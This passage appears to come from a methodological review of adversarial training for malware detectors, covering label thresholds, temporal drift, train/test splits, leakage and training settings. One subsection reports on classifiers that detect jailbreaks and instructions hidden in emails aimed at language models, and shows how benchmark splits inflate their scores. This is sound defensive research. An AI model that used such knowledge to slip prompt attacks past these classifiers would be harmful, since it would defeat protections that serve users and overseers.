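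For some detectors, the threshold could reverse a paper's conclusion. When the surrogate matched the target, random modifications evaded DRMD 16.8% of the time at a threshold of 2 and 57.0% at a threshold of 4. Researchers could train detectors under both thresholds and attack only malware that all of them catch, so that any remaining difference in the random attack's evasion rate would come from the detectors.

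The threshold can also change the measured gain from adversarial training. If hardening reduced REPLICANT's success rate to 10% at both thresholds, the absolute gain would be 69 points at a threshold of 2 and 84 points at a threshold of 4. The relative gains would be similar, at 87% and 89%.

Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2 because it keeps more of the malware population and earlier work found it to be the lowest stable choice. Researchers can test several thresholds if a dataset includes the number of flags for each app. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) provides these counts for 858,859 Android apps. However, it excludes apps with one to three flags, so researchers can raise the threshold above 4 but cannot lower it to 2.

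### Temporal luck

Testing a detector on apps newer than its training data is more realistic than a random split, but the result still depends on which years a team happens to choose. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They trained each detector on one year of apps and tested it on the next, then moved both forward by a year. On Transcendent, the AUT varied widely:

| Detector | 2014 → 2015 | 2015 → 2016 | 2016 → 2017 | 2017 → 2018 | Mean ± standard deviation |
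|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |

MalScan, which analyses how an app's functions call each other, is the best of these four detectors in the last column, but it trails Drebin by 10 to 33 points in the other three columns. A paper that used 2017 data for training and 2018 data for testing could correctly report that MalScan beat Drebin. On APIGraph, most detectors varied less, but RAMDA still scored 0.81 for one pair of years and 0.59 for another.

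Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several pairs of years, but only seven of the 42 Android malware datasets in their survey came with an evaluation on different temporal splits.

The training year and test year changed together in the table, so it does not show whether a high score came from a good training year or an easy test year. Testing every model on 2018 data would fix the test year, but the gap between training and testing would then range from four years for the 2014 model to one year for the 2017 model. Because the gap is the test year minus the training year, changing any one of the three changes at least one of the others. Averaging over several training years, as McFadden and colleagues do with 2021 and 2022, reduces the influence of any one year but does not remove this problem.

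### Drift that looks like weak robustness

Detectors get worse with age even when nobody attacks them. Kamol and colleagues trained detectors on earlier years and tested them on later ones. With features similar to DREBIN's, LightGBM, a standard decision-tree method, had an average F1 score of 91.6% on apps from the training period, 40.3% after a short gap and 35.7% after a long one. The scores after a gap had standard deviations of 24 to 32 points across years, a further sign of temporal luck.

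Attacking only detected malware keeps these ordinary misses out of the score, but drift still affects the result. McFadden and colleagues attacked unhardened detectors with malware of different ages:

| Malware in the test | REPLICANT | EvadeDroid | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training year | 70.0% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 78.7% | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
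| Three years later | 95.4% | 86.8% | 87.6% |

With the attacks and detectors unchanged, REPLICANT's success rate rose by 25 percentage points over three years, and that of random modifications rose by 41. The detectors' robust accuracy against REPLICANT fell from 30.0% to 4.6%. Detectors probably classify newer malware with less confidence even when they still catch it, so almost any set of benign additions is enough to change the classification.

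The comparison may understate the effect of drift on REPLICANT, which did worst on malware from the training year even though it had been trained on some of it. That malware came from the half of the data that McFadden and colleagues set aside to train surrogates and attacks. The three-year figure needs more caution because it covers only detectors trained on 2021 apps (the dataset has no malware from 2025) and only the small share of 2024 malware that every detector still caught.

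Suppose two teams test the same hardened detector, one on malware from the training year and the other on malware from two years later. If hardening does not remove the effect of this time gap, the second team will report worse robustness and may blame the training method. Comparing the results with those of a detector trained without hardening would reveal part of the problem.

### Class separation in Rubik

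Bostani and colleagues found that hardened models trained on APIGraph often had higher clean performance and robust accuracy than those trained on DREBIN20. To explain this, they plotted both datasets with t-SNE, which draws each app as a point on a flat map and tries to keep apps with similar vectors close together. Malware and benign apps looked more clearly separated in APIGraph. Bostani and colleagues conclude that this separation probably contributed to the better results, and they advise others to prefer datasets with clear class separation.

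The plots cannot establish this, because the datasets also differ in size, period and label threshold. APIGraph's much higher threshold removes more borderline cases, which could by itself make the classes look more distinct. APIGraph's benign apps and malware also come largely from different sources, so the separation on the map may partly reflect differences between Google Play and VirusShare.

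A t-SNE map is also an unreliable measure of separation. t-SNE is designed to preserve close neighbours, so the distance between two clusters on the map may not match their distance in the original 10,000 features. The map also changes with the method's settings. A measure calculated from the original vectors, such as how often an app's nearest neighbour has the opposite label, would allow a fairer comparison.

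Even if unaltered malware and benign apps really were well separated, that would be weak evidence of robustness to attack, because a few added features can move malware across the decision boundary even when the classes are far apart on average. McFadden and colleagues found that a higher label threshold made malware easier to detect but also made attacks more successful. If this also held for hardened models, APIGraph's high threshold would tend to lower their robust accuracy, and something else would have to explain the better results.

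A more direct test would draw two datasets of the same size from one archive and one period, one with borderline apps and one without. Researchers could train vanilla and hardened models on each, then test them all on the same malware. The test set should include borderline samples because a company cannot choose to face only obvious malware. If the models trained on the cleaner data resisted attacks better, that would support the advice. Without a common test, a well-separated dataset may just be easier to classify.

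### Hardening detectors as malware changes

Malware changes over time, so developers have to update their detectors and decide which data to harden them on each time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tests AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that turns programs into images and learns features that work for both old and new programs. The old malware came from March to May 2024. Each month from July, the researchers gave the detector 500 newly labelled programs and tested it on malware from the following month. They hardened it either on the new programs alone or on both old and new.

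The attacks were PGD, which slightly changes the pixels of the image, and MalGuise, which rewrites the program while keeping it working and has access only to the detector's score. The table shows each model's results under the attack it was trained against. For PGD, it uses the weaker of two strengths.

| Attack | No hardening | Hardened on new programs only | Hardened on old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
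| PGD | 100% | 28.6% | 3.2% |
| MalGuise | 13% | 5.1% | 3.2% |

Hardening on the old data made a large difference against PGD. Against MalGuise, it lowered attack success by only about two points, while the detection rate for unaltered malware fell by 32–44 points, compared with at most 4 points when only the new programs were used. Each monthly update also took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76. The best choice of data therefore depended on the attack. Training against one attack did not reliably protect against the other, and PGD still defeated the MalGuise-trained models every time.

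The study's explanation is that PGD changes all programs in similar ways, so what a detector learns from old malware also applies to new malware, whereas MalGuise's changes are specific to each program. This is plausible, but the MalGuise experiments also varied how much unaltered malware the detector was trained on. Altered samples replaced the originals in training, so when the researchers altered only the new malware, the detector still learned from unaltered old samples, but when they altered both, it had little or no unaltered malware to learn from. This could account for much of the fall in clean detection, whatever the age of the data. Training on the altered samples together with the originals would show how much of the fall is due to this replacement.

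McFadden and colleagues studied the same problem on Android with active learning, which retrains the detector every month on a few apps labelled by people. They used the 400 apps the detector was least certain about. The F1 scores below are three-year averages, and the last two columns show REPLICANT's success rates with full access to the detector and with access only to its labels.

| Training | F1 score | Attack success, full access | Attack success, labels only |
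|---|---|---|---|
| No updates or hardening | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning with new adversarial examples | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score and adversarial training greatly reduced attack success, but each barely affected the other measure. When McFadden and colleagues applied ordinary active learning to hardened detectors, the success rate of full-access attacks rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, so the updates had undone part of the hardening. Generating new adversarial examples from each month's malware and adding them to the update prevented almost all of this loss.

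The near-zero success rates make the detectors look safer than they are. McFadden and colleagues trained these attacks once, for the original training period, and did not adapt them as the detectors changed. In a separate test of hardened detectors, the full-access attack succeeded 9.9% of the time. An attacker who retrained every month might also do better against the updated detectors, but the experiment does not measure how much better.

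Drift also changed whether adversarial training appeared to harm or help clean performance. In the first month after training, hardening with REPLICANT lowered the average F1 score from 80.4% to 74.8%, but over three years it raised the average from 26.7% to 29.5%. The contrast was greatest for SecSVM, whose score fell from 78.7% to 60.8% in the first month but rose from 24.7% to 32.2% over the full period. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered malware helped most detectors recognise later variants.

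## Dividing data into training, validation and test sets

How researchers divide their apps partly determines whether drift shows up in a study's results. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set for decisions such as when to stop training, and measure the finished model on the test set. The division also determines how much data the model learns from, how precise the result is, and what kind of new data the result applies to. Readers can't work out the last of these from a ratio such as 67/33.

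### What the ratio changes

In Rubik's experiments, Bostani and colleagues used 67% of each dataset for training and 33% for testing, and set aside a tenth of the training data for validation. DREBIN20 has 15,765 malware samples, so this split gives about 9,500 for fitting the model, 1,060 for validation and 5,200 for testing.

They attacked only 1,000 of the test samples. If a model's true robust accuracy is $p$, the accuracy measured on $n$ random samples falls within this margin about 95% of the time:

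$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a measured rate is near 50%, its 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 test samples and 1.4 points with 5,200. For the difference between two models, each tested on a separate set of 1,000 samples, the margin is 4.4 points, so a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Testing both models on the same malware makes the difference more precise. Suppose the hardened model detects 70 attacked samples that the vanilla model misses, and the vanilla model detects 30 that the hardened one misses. The gain is 4 points, with a margin of only

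$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{70+30-\frac{(70-30)^2}{1000}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points},$$

because the 900 samples on which the models agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty. These margins cover only the choice of malware, and retraining with another random seed adds further variation.

A different ratio would change both the amount of training data and the precision. The table shows four ratios for DREBIN20's malware, each with a tenth of the training part set aside for validation.

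| Training/test ratio | Malware for fitting | For validation | For testing | Margin near 50%, attacking all test malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 7,090 | 790 | 7,880 | ±1.1 points |
| 67/33 | 9,510 | 1,060 | 5,200 | ±1.4 points |
| 80/20 | 11,350 | 1,260 | 3,150 | ±1.7 points |
| 90/10 | 12,770 | 1,420 | 1,580 | ±2.5 points |

Moving from a 50/50 to a 90/10 split gives the model 80% more malware to learn from. If each doubling of the data added five points of robust accuracy, as Prach and Lampert found for images, the larger training set alone would add about four points.

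If the data is split in time order, changing the ratio also changes the date that separates training from test data. DREBIN20's apps are spread evenly over 2016–2018, so a 50/50 split would put apps up to mid-2017 in the training set and those from the following 18 months in the test set. A 90/10 split would extend the training set to September 2018 and leave less than four months for testing. The model would then train on more and newer data, and the test malware would be closer in time to the training data.

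Researchers can avoid this by fixing the test set first. With DREBIN20, they could set aside 5,200 malware samples for testing and 1,060 for validation, along with a proportionate number of benign apps. They could then train on random subsets of the remaining data, drawn from the same months. The ratio would still vary, but they would test every model on the same samples.

### Random, chronological and source-based splits

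A random stratified split draws training and test apps from one pool and keeps the share of malware equal in both. A chronological split tests only on apps newer than the training apps. A leave-one-source-out split tests on a store, archive or dataset that contributed no training apps.

| Split | What a good score shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random stratified | The detector works on more apps from the same sources and months | The model may train on apps newer than those in the test |
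| Chronological | The detector works on later apps | The result depends on the years chosen (temporal luck) |
| Leave-one-source-out | The detector works on an unfamiliar source | Sources also differ in period, labels and malware share |

Comparing scores from two kinds of split can mislead, because the test apps differ as well as the training apps. To measure the advantage of training on apps from the test period, a team could reserve some late apps as a common test set, then train one model on earlier apps and another on a mixture of earlier apps and other late apps. The two training sets would need the same number of malware samples, the same share of malware and the same sources.

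*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* describes a similar test of the effect of source. The test kept the same 10,000 benign apps and changed where the malware came from. When all 1,000 malware samples came from Google Play, detection dropped significantly with both feature sets. The test did not account for time order, so it provides little evidence about detecting future malware, but keeping the benign apps constant makes the malware's source a much more plausible cause of the drop.

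It is unclear whether Rubik splits its data by time or at random. Bostani and colleagues write that both datasets maintain chronological order, but also that they used stratified sampling to make the 67/33 split. They may have trained on the oldest 67% of apps and kept malware at about 10% in both sets, or they may have sampled at random from the whole period, in which case some training apps are newer than some test apps. They also don't specify whether the validation apps come from the end of the training period, or which apps they used to select the 10,000 DREBIN features.

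Two details weakly suggest that the split was random. Bostani and colleagues wanted to minimise distribution shift, which a random split does better than a chronological one. Their vanilla network had an F1 score of 88.9% on DREBIN20. Chow and colleagues, who used a chronological split, found average scores of 55% and 82% for a similar network on apps from 2017 and 2018, but they used different data and trained on only one year at a time.

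The comparison between vanilla and hardened models is fair whether the split was chronological or random, provided both models used the same one. The gain would be evidence about future malware only if the split was chronological; a random split would limit it to malware from the same period.

### Holding out whole datasets of malicious prompts

The choice of split matters just as much for classifiers that protect language models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate benign prompts from malicious ones, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for testing.

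Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. He then held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. He measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

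Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison for each. These are the accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
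| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |

The two accuracies for a dataset were measured on different sets of its prompts, so the small gaps between them may not mean much, though the large ones are more likely to be meaningful.

Holding out even the largest dataset leaves about 86% of the prompts for training, compared with 80% in cross-validation, so a smaller training set can't explain the results. More likely, the classifiers learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising one of them is enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But this can't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

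Part of the AUC gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. He pooled the scores of classifiers trained on different collections of datasets, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The accuracies in the table don't rely on pooled scores, but they do depend on a fixed decision threshold.

Fomin notes that testing on held-out datasets does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt. To measure that, a team could train vanilla and hardened models on data that excludes one source, then attack them with adversarially modified malware from that source. The team could start with Rubik's two datasets, although both cover 2016–2018. It would have to remove any apps that appear in both datasets and apply the same label threshold to each.

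### When to stop adversarial training

Validation is especially important in adversarial training because robust overfitting often leaves the final model less robust than an earlier one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) drew attention to this problem in image classifiers in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates. By the end of training, this had fallen to 48.6%. Across four image datasets and two types of perturbation bound, the final robust accuracy was between 1.2 and 31.8 percentage points below the best.

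This had distorted comparisons between training methods by confounding the method with the stopping time. TRADES, then a leading method, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over ordinary adversarial training with PGD. But that result came from a copy of the model saved early in training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they stopped PGD training early, the resulting model reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same test attack.

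In these comparisons, the best checkpoint was the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This inflates the result, because a checkpoint can score highest partly by luck. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop. The model chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there, so the inflation was only 0.2 points.

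The inflation from selecting a model by its test score could be larger in malware studies that choose among many settings using few attacked samples. Suppose a team tests 20 models, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%, on separate sets of 1,000 samples. The standard error of each score is 1.6 points, and the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 3 points too high. Checkpoints from one training run, all tested on the same samples, share much of their error, which may be why Rice and colleagues found so little inflation. The measured gain from adversarial training would also be too high if the team used test scores to select the hardened model but not the baseline.

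Data volume also affects when it is best to stop training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that, without generated images, the best checkpoint came before epoch 90 of 400. With 20 million generated images, the best and final checkpoints differed only slightly. A study of dataset size that always used the final checkpoint could therefore overstate the benefit of more data, because models trained on less data would overfit more.

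Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists studies that trace it to particular subsets of adversarial examples or to the dynamics of training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* mentions label noise as another explanation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the min-max objective, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes, and reports that giving them different objectives eliminated robust overfitting. Label noise would be a concern for malware detectors, because their labels come from antivirus engines that often disagree. But this evidence comes from images, so malware researchers need to plot robust accuracy during training to check whether their own models overfit this way.

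### Which attack to validate with

Using separate malware for validation keeps the test samples from influencing which model is chosen, but information can still leak if validation and testing use the same attack. If a team chooses the checkpoint that best resists PK-Greedy and then tests it with PK-Greedy on new malware, the result shows how well the model resists an attack that the team has already prepared for.

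Based on Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's results, a team that validated with PGD-ℓ1 would choose AT-MaxMA over AT-rFGSM. If it also tested only with PGD-ℓ1, it would report an attack success rate of about 33% and would not learn that σ-zero succeeds more often against AT-MaxMA than against AT-rFGSM.

One solution is to train with PGD, validate with PK-Greedy and test with EvadeDroid, then repeat the experiment with PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid swapped. The team should not revise the models after seeing the first test results, or the second test would no longer be independent.

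Validating on only unaltered apps also keeps the test attack from influencing which checkpoint is chosen, but the checkpoint with the best F1 score on those apps may not be very robust.

Realistic attacks are slow, which limits how often a team can use them for validation. Bostani and colleagues report about one second per adversarial example for a faster version of PK-Greedy that works on feature vectors. At that rate, attacking 1,060 validation samples takes 18 minutes per checkpoint, or 12 hours for 40 checkpoints. PGD takes at most a minute and a half per checkpoint. A team could use PGD to choose a few checkpoints and run the realistic validation attack only on those.

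### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

Two different apps can have identical feature vectors, so a model cannot tell them apart. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* found many such pairs with one app in the training set and the other in the test set, even in chronological splits. In one case study, a random forest beat a graph neural network on the full test set, but the graph network performed better after the researchers removed test apps that were identical or nearly identical to training apps. In the other case study, the ranking did not change, but the winner's lead shrank considerably on one of two datasets.

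Leakage of this kind could inflate the gain from adversarial training as well as clean performance. If a test sample has the same vector as a training sample, the attack used in training has probably already tried many of the possible alterations to it, so some of the measured robustness would be memorisation. Leakage may also distort comparisons between feature representations. RAMDA's vectors are much shorter than DREBIN's, so more apps probably share identical ones, which could account for some of RAMDA's advantage in Rubik. Counting the duplicates in each representation would show whether the problem is serious.

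Deleting duplicate files doesn't always remove the overlap between training and test sets. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined datasets of programs converted into images. In one, every file was unique, yet 14.9% of the test images were identical to a training image. When they retrained classifiers on splits without near-duplicates, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of seven datasets.

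Larson and Leach tested whether the smaller training sets had caused the drop in accuracy by enlarging one with more copies of its own images. Accuracy did not improve, and they concluded that the drop came from the test images that had copies in the training set.

How much leakage near-duplicates cause depends on how programs are represented. In one collection of Windows malware, 19.7% of the images had near-duplicates, and removing them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. Only 2.2% of the feature vectors for the same programs had near-duplicates, and removing those did not lower accuracy. Larson and Leach also cite an Android study in which removing duplicate feature vectors left supervised classifiers' accuracy largely unchanged. Researchers therefore have to measure leakage in their own data.

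One simple way to handle near-copies shared between the training and test sets is to remove test samples that closely resemble any training sample, as *PhreshPhish* (2025) does for phishing websites. This keeps the time order intact but makes the test less realistic, because real detectors do encounter near-copies of known malware. The Android leakage study argues that signatures can catch known malware more efficiently, so a learned detector is most useful on the rest. Reporting scores with and without the near-copies would measure both realistic performance and performance on unfamiliar samples.

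The other way is to group related samples before splitting and keep each group within one set. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) does this for Windows files. It splits benign files by software component, so that versions of one program never end up in different sets. It splits malware by date, fitting models on samples from before November 2019, tuning them on samples from November and December 2019, and testing on samples from January to September 2020.

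### Altered copies and borrowed code

Adversarial retraining creates a leak of its own if a team generates altered malware before splitting the data. Suppose the team makes $k$ altered copies of every malware sample, pools them with the originals and puts 67% of the pool in the training set at random. The chance that a test sample has at least one relative in training is about

$$1 - 0.33^{k}.$$

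That is 67% with one copy per sample and 96% with three. The retrained model may recognise the original malware behind the altered test samples, which would make it look more robust than it is. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) measured this kind of leakage in a set of data-centre hardware images that includes altered copies. It found that 75% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set under a random split, and none did when the data was split by group.

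The remedy is to split the original malware first and alter each part separately. Adversarial training normally does this because it generates its examples from the training set during training.

The benign code that attacks insert can also leak between training and test sets. If the training and test attacks insert the same pieces of code, a hardened model may learn to ignore those pieces without becoming more resistant to inserted benign code in general. Researchers could test for this by taking the code for training attacks and test attacks from separate groups of benign apps. If robust accuracy is much lower with the unfamiliar code, part of the original gain came from memorising the pieces used in training.

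### Two protocols

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows how to arrange a chronological split with a separate validation period. It introduces MalSets, a detector whose malware score cannot fall when an attacker adds features, and compares it with 12 other detectors on the Hypercube dataset.

| Period | Use |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Initial training |
| January–June 2022 | Validation, with no results reported |
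| July 2022–December 2024 | Testing |

For each month from January 2022, Herzog and colleagues test the detectors on the new apps and then train them on 400 of those apps. A test app can therefore become training data only after the detectors have been tested on it. The researchers average their results over five random seeds.

They also require features to be selected using only data from before the test period. In Hypercube, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period never appear in the training year. Selecting features from the whole dataset would give the detector inputs that nobody could have known about in 2021.

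This protocol keeps future data out of training, but it uses only one boundary between training and testing, so the results can still depend on where that boundary happens to fall. Splitting by time also doesn't remove near-duplicates.

Repeating an experiment on several random splits makes the results less dependent on any one split. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They drew five random splits of each dataset, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and ran every model three times on each split. They chose each model's settings on unaltered validation data, then attacked 50 test nodes that the model classified correctly.

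With 50 targets, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in a single run, so repetition is essential. One simple attack on the Squirrel dataset succeeded 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so a single split could have made it look useless or highly effective.

Ngo and colleagues also found that tuning a model's settings properly can change how strong an attack appears. For one attack that corrupts the training data, the success rate on one type of network differed by about 15 points on average between tuned and fixed settings. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on two datasets but sometimes more robust on a third, so skipping tuning can make an attack look either weaker or stronger than it would with tuning.

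Random splits ignore time, so malware researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different boundary dates instead. Hypercube covers 48 months, so a team could train on 12 months, validate on the next six and test on the following 12, then move all three periods forward by six months at a time. This gives four splits, which would be the same for every vanilla and hardened model. Neighbouring test periods would overlap by six months, so the four results would not be fully independent. Moving forward by a year each time would remove the overlap but leave only two splits.

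## Training settings: perturbation bound, adversarial fraction and tuning effort

Adversarial training has many settings, so two teams can use the same apps, split and classifier and still produce very different hardened models. The perturbation bound, attack type and number of attack steps change the inner problem of the min-max objective, while the adversarial fraction, learning rate, weight decay and stopping rule change the outer problem.

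Bostani and colleagues varied the perturbation bound in one experiment and the adversarial fraction in another. They ran each experiment with two attacks, PGD and JSMA, which produce adversarial examples that differ in confidence.

### The bound and clean performance

With a larger bound, the training attack can make malware look more like benign software. Training still teaches the model to label these samples as malware, which can make it worse at recognising real benign apps. The table shows F1 scores on unaltered DREBIN20 apps at two bounds for each classifier.

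| Features | Classifier | Vanilla | Bounds | Hardened with PGD | Hardened with JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Neural network | 88.9 | 50 → 80 | 89.7 → 88.9 | 89.0 → 88.8 |
| DREBIN | Linear SVM | 86.1 | 65 → 100 | 76.2 → 72.6 | 82.5 → 82.5 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 81.4 | 70 → 85 | 79.4 → 78.9 | 80.8 → 82.0 |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 82.8 | 50 → 90 | 81.7 → 81.5 | 81.5 → 81.3 |
| RAMDA | Linear SVM | 71.3 | 25 → 65 | 51.8 → 51.0 | 54.6 → 53.1 |
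| RAMDA | Decision tree | 79.5 | 30 → 75 | 70.7 → 63.8 | 75.4 → 72.3 |

The neural network never lost more than 1.5 points. The linear SVM lost 13.5 points on DREBIN features with PGD at a bound of 100, and almost 20 points on RAMDA features at a bound of 25. RAMDA vectors are much shorter, so a bound of 25 allows a larger relative change to them than a bound of 100 does to DREBIN vectors. This test uses unattacked apps, so the training bound is the only setting that changed within each row.

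An F1 score doesn't show whether missed malware or false alarms became more common. Suppose 10% of apps are malware. A model that catches 90% of the malware with a precision of 61% has an F1 score of about 73%, and so does a model that catches 61% with a precision of 90%. The first wrongly flags 6.4% of benign apps and the second less than 1%. False alarm rates would show whether the hardened SVM resembles the first model, in which case some of its robustness comes from flagging more apps of every kind.

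### Training and test bounds that rise together

The robustness results are harder to interpret because the limit on the test attack rose with the training bound. The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can hide an effect. It gives robust accuracy for every pairing of three training bounds with three test bounds.

| Invented example | Tested at 10 | Tested at 50 | Tested at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
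| Vanilla | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Trained at 10 | **80%** | 40% | 15% |
| Trained at 50 | 85% | **65%** | 35% |
| Trained at 100 | 85% | 70% | **55%** |

Against an attacker who can change 50 features, the relative gain rises from 14% to 50% and then 57% as the training bound increases. A study that always matches the two bounds would find that the training bound makes no difference, because it would include only the bold figures, where the relative gain is 50% in all three cases.

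Bostani and colleagues report no trend in robustness for neural networks and decision trees as the perturbation bound increased. This could mean the training bound doesn't matter, or that better training offset the stronger attacks. The linear SVM became more robust at higher bounds, on DREBIN features with PGD and on RAMDA features with JSMA. Those gains must come at least in part from the training bound, because a stronger test attack alone would not make a hardened model more robust.

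Experiments with matched bounds measure how much protection a defender gets after guessing the attacker's limit correctly. But defenders don't know that limit in advance, so they also need to know what happens when the guess is wrong.

The smaller experiment in the study's appendix comes closer to answering this. It used training bounds of 100 to 800 features and set separate limits of 5 to 100 on the test attack. The linear SVM gained nothing from the larger bounds and sometimes got worse. The neural network improved slightly against EvadeDroid, and the decision tree improved against PK-Greedy, mainly when the attack was tightly limited. Bostani and colleagues conclude that very large bounds bring little or no benefit.

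This conclusion holds for attackers who stay within the training bound, because no test attack could change more than 100 features and every model in the appendix trained with a bound of at least 100. The appendix doesn't test attackers who exceed the training bound. It also doesn't report clean performance, so a model that seems to gain from a bound of 600 may just flag more apps.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of training a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 images. They usually trained with a bound that let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, then tested the networks with PGD at several bounds. The table gives robust accuracy for three of the methods: ATAS, which takes a single attack step per image; ordinary adversarial training with ten steps of PGD; and TRADES.

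| Training method | Tested at 3 | At 5 | At 9 | At 13 | At 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 74.3% | 60.8% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |
| TRADES | 69.1% | 61.2% | 45.9% | 32.6% | 20.1% |

Each of the three methods performs best at some test bound. ATAS performs best at 3 but worst at 17, so a paper that tested only at 3 would recommend it.

Testing malware detectors in this way would need no new training, because Bostani and colleagues already have the hardened models. They report that a robustness evaluation took 13 minutes per model, compared with at least four hours for training, so testing one model at five bounds would take about an hour for each attack.

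### AE confidence

The model's confidence in its wrong prediction on an adversarial example depends on when the attack stops. PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its steps and bound allow. The version of JSMA that Podschwadt and Takabi describe adds one feature at a time and stops as soon as the model's prediction changes, so the example lies just across the decision boundary. They allowed up to 25 changes, but the attack made an average of 1.9 on one dataset and 13.6 on the other.

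If Rubik's version stops in the same way, raising JSMA's bound from 50 to 100 would barely change its examples. This would fit two observations by Bostani and colleagues. As the bound rose, the confidence of PGD's examples increased, while that of JSMA's stayed about the same. On RAMDA features, the linear SVM's F1 score dropped at a JSMA bound of 5 and remained stable as the bound increased further. Stopping in this way would also mean that PGD and JSMA examples with the same nominal bound differ in the number of changed features as well as in confidence.

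Bostani and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models trained on DREBIN20, each pair identical except for the training attack, to see which attack hardens models better. They tested every pair against PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, for a total of 240 comparisons. The model trained with JSMA was more robust in 120 of them.

Neither attack therefore did better more often overall, which is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't always need high-confidence examples. But the choice of attack may still matter, because an even split doesn't reflect the size of each difference and can result from opposite effects cancelling out. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy each attack added, at one bound per classifier.

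| Features | Classifier | Bound | Against PK-Greedy: PGD / JSMA | Against EvadeDroid: PGD / JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Neural network | 50 | 32.6 / 59.3 | 27.6 / 48.4 |
| DREBIN | Linear SVM | 100 | 46.1 / 0.4 | 49.0 / 0.4 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 70 | 32.1 / 46.8 | 15.0 / 17.7 |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 90 | 45.7 / 47.8 | 57.6 / 61.0 |
| RAMDA | Linear SVM | 25 | 74.9 / 35.4 | 71.2 / 73.7 |
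| RAMDA | Decision tree | 75 | 61.1 / 11.3 | 53.3 / 0.7 |

The better attack depends on the classifier, which is a clear case of interaction. Bostani and colleagues give exact figures for 24 comparisons, including these 12. JSMA did better in all eight that involved a neural network, though some of its leads on RAMDA features were small enough to be chance. It did better in only three of the 16 that involved an SVM or a tree.

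Bostani and colleagues suggest that high-confidence examples can shift a linear boundary far, which covers more of the region attackers use. The shift also lowers F1 substantially. On DREBIN features, the PGD-hardened SVM gained 46 points against PK-Greedy but lost 13.5 points of F1, while the JSMA-hardened SVM gained almost nothing and lost 3.6.

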